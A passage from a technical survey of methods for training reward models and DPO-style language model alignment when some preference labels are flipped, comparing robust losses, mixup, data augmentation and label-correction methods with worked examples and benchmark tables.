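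Label smoothing at α = 0.05 made almost no difference, as expected from the mathematics. Both robust losses averaged higher than PEBBLE alone on every task. Better calibration can't explain these gains, because they were in true reward or task success.

The large spreads make it hard to rank the robust losses. The clearest improvements came from both losses on the quadruped task, where they nearly doubled the reward with little variation, and from the absolute error on the button task. On Walker, the absolute error's advantage of 22 is small compared with its standard deviation of 295.

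Dropping pairs had the highest average among the added defences on all four tasks, but it had help. Cheng and colleagues let it discard up to 30% of the pairs at each step, exactly the share of flipped labels. Developers with real data wouldn't know that share. (RIME's own filter, which estimates which labels to trust, scored higher still.)

### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on any dataset close to the one observed. It normally does this by optimising for the worst such dataset, which gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. This would be harmful when some labels are flipped, because those examples often have the highest loss.

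Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe their method, Dr. DPO, as guarding against the worst case, but its formula does the reverse. It chooses the weights that make the recorded labels look most likely. The loss is

−β′ log E[σ(Δ)^(1/β′)]

where E is the average over the pairs and β′ controls how far the weights can depart from equal ones. As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a smaller β′ tilts training more sharply towards pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. At the default β′ = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(Δ), which is smallest exactly when the average absolute error is smallest. Dr. DPO therefore shares the strengths and weaknesses of the absolute error.

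Wu and colleagues tested it on the helpful and harmless data with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. Without added flips, it ordered 66.2% of test pairs as labelled, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% flips, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%.

When 40% of the labels were wrong, DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wu and colleagues ruled out greater drift from the reference model as an explanation, since Dr. DPO had moved slightly less far from it than DPO had. But added errors shouldn't improve a model, and Dr. DPO's accuracy fell, so the win rates probably overstate the benefit.

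Liang and colleagues combine the two losses, giving the absolute error 14 times the weight of cross-entropy. A strongly disputed label keeps about a quarter of the maximum pull, so the model can still correct its mistakes. In a test on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this loss alone had a win rate of 89.2% without added label flips, below DPO's 90.6%. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. The drop on clean data is uncertain because Liang and colleagues took DPO's 90.6% from an earlier publication instead of training that model themselves.

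Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) propose in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reduces the influence of disputed labels even further. They call a loss redescending if the influence of a flipped label falls to zero as the model assigns that label a lower probability, and they argue that no earlier preference method has this property. However, the absolute error, which their comparison omits, has it, and so does Dr. DPO according to the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive.

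At its default setting, the Hölder-DPO loss is

−3σ(Δ)² + 2σ(Δ)³

Its values at Δ and −Δ add up to −1, so it is also a symmetric loss. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% flips, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. But when Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that their trained model rated least plausible from the helpful and harmless data, plain DPO trained on the remaining pairs did better than Hölder-DPO trained on all the pairs. They expected this, since simpler methods can learn more effectively once most of the errors are gone.

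### A robust method that flattens

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do prepare for the worst case. They object that earlier methods guard against changes in prompts and answers as well as in preferences, which makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer an answer, and lets an imagined adversary move q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) in the direction that hurts the model most. Apart from a limit that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, this adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

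√(ρq(1 − q)) · |Δ|

The penalty shrinks margins, especially when opinion is divided. With ρ = 0.1 and enough data, a 90% preference becomes 80.5%, a 70% preference becomes 55.5%, and anything weaker than about 65% becomes a tie. Label flips shrink margins further. At ε = 0.3, flips reduce a 99% preference to 69.6% in the labels, and the penalty then reduces it to 55%. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and the method is identical to DPO.

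Kim and colleagues compared the three methods on UltraFeedback and on a public health task, in which a language model writes rules for choosing which mothers should get phone calls from health workers. The ranges for DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback cover three values of ρ:

| Test and judge | Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, reward model | 0 | 29.8% | 29.4% | 27.2–32.6% |
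| UltraFeedback, reward model | 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.0–27.8% |
| UltraFeedback, reward model | 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0–24.1% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |
| Public health, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Public health, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

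With no labels flipped, plain DPO won the public health test by a wide margin and beat every version of DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the reward model as the judge, both alternatives scored higher than DPO-PRO when 30% of labels were flipped, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level under that judge.

DPO-PRO leads on UltraFeedback when 60% of labels are flipped. Most labels are then wrong, so a method does well by learning less from them. This advantage comes from flattening and does not involve recovering the true preferences.

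In the public health results, the robust methods did better than DPO when 30% of labels were flipped. But both robust methods scored far higher than they did with clean labels, and DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 percentage points. Randomly flipping labels can't add information about what people prefer, so either chance or the judge probably accounts for much of that rise. Either may also have widened DPO's lead on clean labels.

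## Mixup and other data augmentation

A robust loss reduces a label's influence when the reward model confidently predicts the opposite. Mixup can have a similar effect with the ordinary loss, because it blends each comparison with another before training. Other forms of data augmentation crop clips, use the reward model to label new pairs, or build pairs with an obvious winner.

### How to mix two comparisons

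Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup for classifiers in *mixup* (2018). The method draws two training examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, and trains on a blend of them:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The weight λ comes from a Beta distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with both parameters set to s. At s = 1 every weight is equally likely. At s = 0.1, about four draws in five give one example more than 90% of the weight, so most blends are close to an original example. The loss is cross-entropy with ỹ as a soft target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *SelectMix* that this loss equals λ times the loss for the first label plus 1 − λ times the loss for the second, both computed at the blended input.

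Mixup blends the first output of one comparison with the first output of another, and blends their second outputs with the same λ. It then blends the labels, where 1 means that the first output won and 0 means that the second did.

Clips are easy to blend because each is a list of joint angles, speeds and motor commands, so two clips of equal length can be averaged moment by moment. The result may be a movement that no robot could make, but the reward model can still score it. Training on such blends discourages abrupt changes in the score between real examples.

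Averaging words makes no sense, so for text the blending has to happen inside the network. A convenient place is the vector the language model computes for a whole answer just before the final layer turns it into a score. Because that layer is linear, blending two vectors gives the same weighted average of their scores, and the same holds for margins. Mixing at this point therefore only changes how the margins enter the loss, which makes its effect on wrong labels easy to calculate.

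### Why the order of presentation matters

Suppose a correct comparison has a margin of 3, and a flipped one has a margin of −1 because the reward model ranks its two responses in the opposite order from the label. Ordinary training gives each comparison half the weight in the loss, and mixup blends the two comparisons in equal parts.

If both comparisons list the recorded winner first, both labels are 1, so the blended label is also 1. The blended margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The flipped label's pull is then ½ × σ(−1) = 0.13, compared with ½ × σ(1) = 0.37 in ordinary training.

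Now suppose the flipped comparison lists its winner second. Its label is 0, and the first output's score minus the second's is +1. The blended difference is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, but the blended label is one half, which asks for a difference of zero. Training lowers the correct margin. The table shows how strongly each method raises the recorded margins:

| Training | Correct comparison | Flipped comparison |
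|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Mixed, both winners first | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mixed, winners in opposite places | −0.19 | 0.19 |

The damage in the last row comes from the winners being in opposite places, not from the flip. A half-and-half blend of two such comparisons pulls their recorded margins towards each other, even if both labels are right. Ordinary training doesn't depend on the order of the outputs, because swapping them along with the label leaves the loss unchanged.

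With unlimited labels, the two versions of mixup lead to quite different scores. Consider first a single pair with its winner always listed first, where a share p of the recorded labels favours output a. Two labels drawn at random both favour a with probability p² and both oppose it with probability (1 − p)². If they disagree, their margins cancel and the blend has no effect. The margin therefore settles at

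log(p² / (1 − p)²) = 2 log(p / (1 − p))

The margin is exactly twice what ordinary training gives. The doubling also holds for blends of different pairs, as long as the scores can match every recorded share.

In the earlier three-pair example, half-and-half blends give these scores, with A fixed at 0:

| Training | Flip rate | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Mixup, winner first | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
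| Mixup, random order | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 2.87 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| Mixup, winner first | 0.2 | 1.97 | 3.95 | 2.69 |
| Mixup, random order | 0.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

Listing winners first changes only the scale of the scores. At a 20% flip rate, B's score is close to its true value of 2, but only by coincidence, since the same method doubles the scores when there are no flips. C still ranks above D. Retuning the KL penalty would cancel the doubling.

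Random order does worse because it shrinks the large gap between A and D and slightly widens the smaller gaps, which puts C above D even with clean labels. Label smoothing causes the same error on these pairs.

Drawing λ at random weakens the doubling and makes it uneven. If all the comparisons are of one kind, winners are listed first and every value of λ is equally likely, the margin for a recorded share of 73% rises by almost half, from 0.99 to 1.43, while the margin for a share of 90% rises by a third, from 2.2 to 2.9.

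A paper that applies mixup to comparisons should therefore state whether the winner always comes first in each pair or the order is random. In experiments based on PEBBLE, the label records whether the first or the second clip won, so mixing the comparisons as stored is equivalent to mixing them in random order. Developers can safely put the winner first if the reward model scores each output separately. With this ordering, a model that reads both answers together and predicts A or B, like GRAM, would learn to answer "A" every time.

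### Do wrong labels spread?

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied mixup to comparisons of robot clips in *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, describe the method as training on linear combinations of preferences. They see an advantage in its needing no additional training, unlike methods that train a classifier to find wrong labels, but object that false preferences can spread through these combinations and degrade learning.

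The objection is correct that mixup increases the number of examples affected by wrong labels. At a 20% flip rate, 36% of random blends contain at least one wrong label. But each wrong label carries only part of the weight in its blend. Across all blends, wrong labels still make up 20% of the total weight, but mixup changes how strongly they influence the model.

With winners listed first, mixup's effect on the pull of a wrong label depends on what the reward model has already learned. Early in training, when all margins are near zero, a wrong label in a half-and-half blend pulls exactly as hard as it would alone. Later, if the model's ranking contradicts the wrong label and matches its partner's label, the wrong label's pull falls, as it did above from 0.37 to 0.13. But if the model has memorised the wrong label, at a margin of 3, and misjudges a correct partner, at −1, the wrong label's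 pull rises from 0.02 to 0.13 and the correct label's falls from 0.37 to 0.13, because mixup evens out the two pulls regardless of which label is right.

This calculation assumes that scores blend linearly, which is only roughly true for clips, so how well the method works on them has to be measured in experiments. Hosseini and colleagues tested Heo and colleagues' method, under the name MCP, on control tasks with four simulated annotators. In one setting, one of the four answered at random, which reverses about 12.5% of all labels.

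On Sweep-Into, a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, every method learned something under these conditions. MCP and plain PEBBLE both finished below RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, and below Hosseini and colleagues' own method, which learns how far to trust each annotator. When a hostile annotator replaced the random one, MCP's success rate stayed near zero.

These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they cover only one kind of noise at one rate. They suggest that mixup has little or no advantage over ordinary training at moderate flip rates. There is even less evidence on text comparisons, so the linear calculation is the best available guide. It gives little reason to expect mixup to recover the order of the answers, though mixup could still help by limiting memorisation when each pair has a single label.

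### Choosing what to mix

There are many more measurements from image classification. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary training with mixup on several datasets with wrong labels. They also proposed SelectMix, which splits the data into parts and predicts each image's label with a network that wasn't trained on that image. When the prediction disagrees with the recorded label, SelectMix blends the image with a trusted image of the predicted class and uses a blend of the two labels as the target. It leaves all other images unchanged.

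Their experiments included a useful control, which blends at random but first replaces every recorded label with the prediction. In each cell of the table, the first number is the best test accuracy at any point in training, and the second is the average over the last ten passes through the data:

| Dataset and wrong labels | No mixup | Mixup | Mixup with predicted labels | SelectMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
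| CIFAR-10 photos, 40% noise | 83.0 / 64.9% | 84.4 / 69.5% | 90.0 / 89.9% | 91.3 / 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 80% noise | 31.8 / 17.5% | 56.9 / 21.6% | 40.8 / 38.4% | 44.4 / 42.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 40% human errors | 77.2 / 62.5% | 82.4 / 68.3% | 88.3 / 88.0% | 90.5 / 90.2% |
| MNIST digits, 50% noise | 99.4 / 99.3% | 99.5 / 71.2% | 99.5 / 99.4% | 99.6 / 99.6% |

Liu and colleagues motivate their method with an earlier finding that mixup lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. But in their own experiments, plain mixup beat ordinary training at every noise level they tried on that dataset. On MNIST, mixup did serious harm, but only late in training. Mixup evidently doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels, and whether it helps can depend on when training stops.

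Most of SelectMix's advantage seems to come from the predicted labels. At 40% noise, they raised mixup's final accuracy from 69.5% to 89.9%, and choosing partners added only one more point. Choosing partners added about two points on the human errors and nearly four at 80% noise. The choice of s sometimes mattered more than the choice of partners. On the human errors, SelectMix finished at 90.2% with s = 1 and at 78.1% with s = 0.1, which keeps most blends close to an original example.

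SelectMix's rule for choosing partners doesn't carry over well to comparisons. With two classes, the predicted class of a suspicious comparison is always the opposite of its label, so the partner's winner is in the opposite position. When scores blend linearly, this is the harmful arrangement from the first table. An equal blend with a trusted comparison at a margin of 3 has a target of one half and pulls the trusted margin down. Keeping winners first or reversing the suspicious label before mixing avoids this.

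### Cropped clips and the reward model's own labels

Some augmentation keeps the recorded label and alters only the outputs. SURF, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2022 to reduce the number of labels PEBBLE needs, trains on shorter sections cropped from the two clips. When the reward model is confident about a pair that no annotator has judged, SURF also adds the model's prediction to the training data as a pseudo-label.

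Cropping leaves the flip rate unchanged, because every crop of a mislabelled comparison inherits the wrong label. It can also add errors. If a robot loses a comparison because it stumbles in the first five steps of a 50-step clip, 6 of the 11 possible 40-step crops leave out the stumble but keep the label. The benefit of cropping is that the network sees many versions of each clip, which makes it harder to memorise any one of them.

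Pseudo-labels are riskier when some labels are wrong. At a 20% flip rate, no output wins more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so a reward model that matches the recorded shares would rarely give any output a 95% chance of winning. Predictions that clear a 95% threshold will often come from a network that has memorised its labels and become overconfident. Adding those predictions to the data as certain labels reinforces what the network has learned, including its mistakes.

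Cheng and colleagues tested SURF against PEBBLE with the teacher that reverses its answers at random. The figures are averages over five error rates, the highest of them 30%, with ten runs at each rate. The first three tasks measure true reward and the others the percentage of successful attempts:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 211 ± 195 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 341 ± 178 |
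| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 126 ± 40 |
| Button press | 50.1 ± 29.5 | 42.6 ± 27.6 |
| Sweep into | 19.1 ± 29.8 | 16.0 ± 22.9 |
| Hammer | 26.2 ± 32.1 | 11.4 ± 22.8 |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, although only the gaps on Walker and Cheetah are large compared with the spread, which includes differences between error rates as well as between runs. Two other methods designed to need fewer labels also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. Cheng and colleagues report that some of these methods matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were few but became ineffective as the error rate rose. They conclude that pursuing efficiency makes a method depend too heavily on the quality of its labels.

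Noise may not explain the whole gap. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues compared the same two methods with error-free labels and expressed each score as a share of what an agent achieves with the true reward. SURF still scored lower than PEBBLE, with 0.55 against 0.70 on walking and running tasks and 0.31 against 0.36 on robot-arm tasks. The gap was much wider in Cheng and colleagues' test on Walker, where SURF earned less than a third of PEBBLE's reward. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different numbers of labels, but it is consistent with flipped labels hurting SURF more than PEBBLE.

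### Restraining the reward model when labels are few

Bai and colleagues address the same shortage of labels as SURF but add no examples. Their method, STAR, has two parts. The first is label smoothing, which they call preference margin regularisation. The second estimates future reward using only actions that the agent has already tried, and penalises the agent for straying from the choices implied by that cautious estimate.

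Removing each part in turn gives a clear view of what smoothing contributes. The scores are true reward for Cheetah and the percentage of successful attempts for the two robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Labels | Neither part | Smoothing only | Restraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 100 | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window open | 100 | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep into | 4,000 | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

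Smoothing helped on every task, with and without the restraint. Better calibration can't explain gains in true reward or task success. A change in the scale of the rewards probably doesn't explain them either, at least in the runs without the restraint, which had no penalty to weigh the rewards against.

But the scripted teacher in these experiments made no mistakes, so smoothing had no wrong labels to repair. It seems to have helped by reducing overfitting to a small number of correct ones. The best values of α fit this explanation. Even α = 0.01 made a noticeable difference, and tasks with few labels did best with larger values than tasks with many. When Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues reversed 10% or 30% of the labels, smoothing barely helped.

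Bai and colleagues also trained STAR on comparisons made by real people, which presumably contain some errors. Its average score was slightly higher than the best competing method's on two groups of tasks (58.7 against 55.9 and 91.5 against 88.7) and slightly lower on a third (77.0 against 79.3). These runs used both parts of STAR together, so they don't show how much smoothing contributed.

### New pairs that break false cues

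For language models, augmentation can also create new comparisons. A reward model may learn to favour long or neatly formatted answers because preferred answers often have these features, whatever the question. *RRM* (2024), short for robust reward model, targets such cues by moving answers between prompts. In some new pairs, one answer was written for the prompt and the other for a different prompt, and the first is labelled as better. In others, both answers come from other prompts, and the pair is labelled a tie.

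Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the original comparisons. Each answer is on topic in some of the new pairs and off topic in others, so the longer one wins about half the time. With equal numbers of old and new pairs, the longer answer wins 60% overall. A reward model that used only length would settle at a margin of 0.41 for the longer answer instead of 0.85. Ties weaken the cue further, because they train the model to score two irrelevant answers equally, whatever their lengths.

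Annotators' mistakes also rarely affect the new labels. If an annotator picked the worse of two answers to a question about tax law, that answer is still better than one about gardening. So the method can counteract feature-dependent flips, such as those of annotators who reward length without reading closely, as long as the feature is unrelated to the prompt. It can't correct uniform flips between two relevant answers, because none of the new pairs compares two such answers. It may also suppress a real preference. If people do want longer answers, breaking the link between length and winning makes the reward model reflect their preferences less accurately.

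A similar technique can be used with models that answer questions about images. SeVa, an earlier method, crops the image at random and uses the DPO loss to train the model to prefer its answer from the full image over its answer from the crop. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, object that random cropping gives no control over how bad the rejected answer is. They use mixup instead, replacing parts of one image with parts of another.

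*MergeMix* compares the same answer paired with two images, the original and a mixed version. The loss is −log σ(Δ − (1 − λ)), where λ is roughly the share of the original image that survives mixing. Δ is a constant times the difference between the answer's average log-probability per token with the original image and with the mixed one. Training aims for a Δ above 0.1 when 90% of the original survives, and above 0.6 when 40% does. The target therefore grows as the difference between the images becomes more obvious.

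No annotator labels these pairs, so there are no human errors to correct, but the automatic label can still be wrong. For example, if the question is about a car and the mixed image still shows the whole car, the image supports the answer as well as before, but training lowers the answer's probability. *MergeMix* also blends images and leaves the answers unchanged, so its results can't show whether blending text comparisons would protect a reward model from wrong labels.

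## Estimating which comparisons are wrong

Label smoothing and the loss corrections apply one rule to every comparison. A method that could identify the wrong labels could discard or reverse them and keep the others at full weight. It would need information beyond the label itself, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

Most methods use the model they are training to estimate which comparisons are wrong. The model's prediction for a pair depends partly on the labels of similar pairs, so a label that contradicts the prediction usually contradicts those labels too. Methods can also use features of the pair, such as the length of the answers, and the annotator's track record when developers know who gave each label.

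### How much a single label can reveal

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not expose every flip. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a judge who knows the true gap d between two outputs and has to decide whether their one label is honest or flipped. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible judge is wrong with probability

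1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-scored item wins 27% of comparisons at a score gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. It is impossible to tell from one label whether it was flipped or records an ordinary upset. A method can classify all n labels correctly only if every gap is at least about log n, which is roughly 10 for 20,000 comparisons. Only errors on clear preferences are therefore reliably detectable, and these are also the errors that distort the scores most.

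### A separate shift for each comparison

Bukharin and colleagues proposed one of the first methods of this kind for preference data, R³M, in 2024. It adds a shift δ to the margin of each comparison and charges for using it:

−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|

Without the charge, the shifts could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing. A charge proportional to the absolute size of δ, known as an ℓ1 penalty, sets many shifts to exactly zero. For a given margin, the best shift is

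δ = log((1 − λ)/λ) − Δ

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. At λ = 0.8, for example, only labels with margins below −1.39 get a shift.

After substituting the best shift back in, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy above the threshold and a straight line with slope −λ below it. R³M therefore amounts to a robust loss that caps each label's pull on the scores at λ. At λ = 0.8, a label at a margin of −5 has a pull of 0.8, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training. A lower λ weakens wrong labels further, but it also gives shifts to many correct ones.

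The cap doesn't fix the three-pair example. With 20% of labels flipped and λ = 0.5, unlimited labels give B, C and D scores of 1.47, 2.95 and 1.90, so C still wrongly ranks above D. No other value of λ corrects the order. As Luo and colleagues point out, R³M's guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share approaches zero. A steady flip rate of 20% violates that condition.

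### Predicting flips from the pair

Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) gives each pair its own flip rate in the forward correction. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average over the two answers and the size of the difference. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

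Unlike a uniform correction, FA-DPO can handle regions where most labels are wrong, because it trains the model towards the rejected answer when the predicted flip rate exceeds one half. But the features used to predict that rate stay the same if the two answers are swapped. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that they are unreliable only when the longer answer won.

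In the main test, Xu and colleagues generated flips with a logistic function of the same features, and reversed every label for which the function exceeded 0.8. They then let FA-DPO see only the length features. The table shows how many clean test pairs a language model with 1 billion parameters ordered correctly:

| Dataset | Flip rate | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
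| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH-Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH-Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

These are gains in accuracy, so FA-DPO did recover preferences here, but the conditions were favourable. The flips followed a fixed rule close to the form the regression assumes, and HH-Golden is an easy dataset on which plain DPO reaches 98.9% with clean labels. If the flips were unrelated to the features, the regression could learn only their average rate.

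The theory has a gap in the same place. One theorem shows that the method learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other that it learns the right flip probabilities if the preferences are correct. Neither covers actual training, which starts with both unknown.

### Updating the probability that a label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is right from two pieces of evidence, the overall flip rate and the model's margin on that label. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is right are

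(1 − ε)/ε × e^Δ

Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded label a margin of −2. From the flip rate alone, the odds that the label is right are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The margin multiplies these odds by e^(−2) = 0.135, which gives 0.54. The probability that the label is right is then 0.54/1.54 = 35%.

RE-PO uses this probability as a soft target. The model currently gives the recorded winner a 12% chance, so the target of 35% raises the margin with a force of 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23. The label is probably wrong, but the update moves the model towards it because the model is 88% confident in the opposite answer and the evidence supports only 65%.

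The forward correction gives the same pull of 0.23 at this margin, and the two agree at every other margin. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), says that the loss reverses direction for labels that are very probably wrong. With the DPO loss, the pull only shrinks and can't reverse as long as the estimated flip rate is below one half, because the target always exceeds the model's current prediction.

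RE-PO adds a way to learn the flip rate. After each batch, it moves its estimate towards the average probability that the labels are wrong. It keeps a separate estimate for each annotator if their identities are known. In the main experiments they weren't, so all labels shared one rate and the method reduced to a forward correction with a learned ε.

Cao and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true rate if the model's preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They also ran tests with a small language model, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct, and the estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability as they flipped more labels.

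The main experiments on RE-PO added no label flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5%, and RE-PO raised this to 35.5%. The gain was 7 points when the assumed share of correct labels started at 90%, but only 2 to 3 points when it started at 55%, 75% or 99%. If the gain came mainly from finding wrong labels, a method that learns the flip rate should be less sensitive to its starting value.

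### Keeping, dropping and reversing

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues designed for control tasks, uses thresholds instead of a probability. Its filter, called a discriminator, sorts comparisons by their loss under the current reward model. It keeps a comparison if the loss is below a lower threshold, reverses the label if the loss is above an upper one, and leaves out the rest. The lower threshold starts loose, while the reward model is still unreliable, and tightens during training.

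RIME's upper threshold is 6.9, so it reverses a label only when the reward model assigns that label a probability below one in a thousand. At a flip rate of 0.2, such a label would be correct at most 0.4% of the time, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that a comparison carries no useful information about which answer is better. Their method first standardises each margin by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation. Call the result z. The weights for the three treatments are then proportional to

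- **keep:** π₁ · e^(z/0.55)
- **reverse:** π₂ · e^(−z/0.55)
- **treat as uninformative:** π₃ · e^(−|z|/1.15)

where π₁, π₂ and π₃ are fixed starting weights. Each treatment has its own loss. Keeping uses the ordinary loss ℓ(Δ), reversing uses ℓ(−Δ), and the third uses log(1 + e^|Δ|), which is smallest at a margin of zero. The final loss mixes all three with plain DPO, and plain DPO gets more weight when no treatment clearly dominates.

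Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it compares each label with the other labels, and can treat the model's mild agreement with a label as strong evidence of an error. Suppose recent margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model gives a label a margin of 0.5. The model agrees with the label, but z is −1.5, so the formula multiplies the odds of reversing the label by more than 200.

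The results depend heavily on the option to reverse labels. On four benchmarks with no added flips, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against plain DPO. This fell to 51.6% without reversal and to 57.6% without the uninformative category. That category was more useful when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated answers. PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of the time against DPO trained on the same data, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO, which must assign every pair a direction.

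It is much less useful for identifying disagreement between people. On 10,461 pairs with several human judgements each, the average weight for "uninformative" was 8.1% when annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they were divided and 10.0% when most chose a tie. The averages are in the right order, but the differences are too small to help much in deciding whether an individual label reflects an error or a minority taste.

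Cho and colleagues also compared several of these methods on 80 prompts after flipping 30% of the training labels. PLC-DPO won 61.9% of the time against DPO trained on clean labels. ROPO, which combines Liang and colleagues' robust loss with filtering, won 56.9%, RE-PO 38.8% and Dr. DPO 33.8%. These are single runs, and with 80 prompts the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO could be chance, but the gap between those two and the others is too large for that.

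### When the model checks its own labels

All these methods except the simplest version of FA-DPO use the model's margins to find errors in its own training labels, so a wrong margin makes correct labels look wrong. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and an early mistake has given some correctly labelled pairs a margin of −4. By Bayes' rule, each of these labels appears to have only a 7% chance of being right. If the method reverses them, training reinforces the mistake by pushing the margin further down, and at −6 the apparent chance is 1%.

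Memorisation causes the opposite failure. If the network has memorised a flipped label and gives it a margin of 3, the label appears to have a 99% chance of being right. If the network memorises every label this well, RE-PO will detect almost no errors, and its estimate of the flip rate will fall towards zero. The method therefore works best after the network has learned the general pattern and before it has memorised the exceptions.

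The common remedy is to train normally at first and correct labels later. With 20% of labels flipped on HH-Golden, this warm-up raised FA-DPO's accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. When Cho and colleagues removed both the warm-up and the confidence check from PLC-DPO, its average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO. Before any labels arrive, PEBBLE gives its agent a bonus for exploring new situations, and RIME warm-starts its reward model on that bonus. This gives the filter a more stable start, but the bonus contains no information about what people prefer.

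A longer warm-up doesn't necessarily improve detection. Cho and colleagues measured how often PLC-DPO gave a randomly chosen flipped label a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing would score 50%. At a 20% flip rate, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the score only from 73.1% to 73.4%. In another test, they flipped labels only on hard pairs, and the score was 29% at a 5% flip rate, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At low flip rates, PLC-DPO therefore tended to give untouched labels higher reversal weights than flipped ones.

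Some errors will remain after any warm-up. Suppose people want correct answers, but the labels are flipped on exactly those pairs where the correct answer is shorter. Every recorded label then favours the longer answer. A model that scores only length fits the data perfectly and gives no reason to correct any label, even if the flipped labels are a minority. Luo and colleagues describe a case with this structure and conclude that their own method, starting from the misled model, would stay close to it. Only outside information, such as a set of trusted labels, could reveal the problem.

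### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues' method, Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), tries to limit the damage from such mistakes by trusting labels unless there is strong evidence against them. Each comparison gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of the recorded label becomes

wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ)

This is the forward correction with a separate flip rate of 1 − w for each comparison, where w is the comparison's weight. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, a weight of one half gives the label no effect, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

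A penalty on −log w keeps most weights at exactly 1. This penalty levels off as w falls, so it stays finite even for a full reversal, whereas R³M's penalty keeps rising with the size of the shift. A label loses weight only if its margin is negative by more than a set number of standard deviations. Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average margin, so it never reduces the weight of a label that matches the model's ranking.

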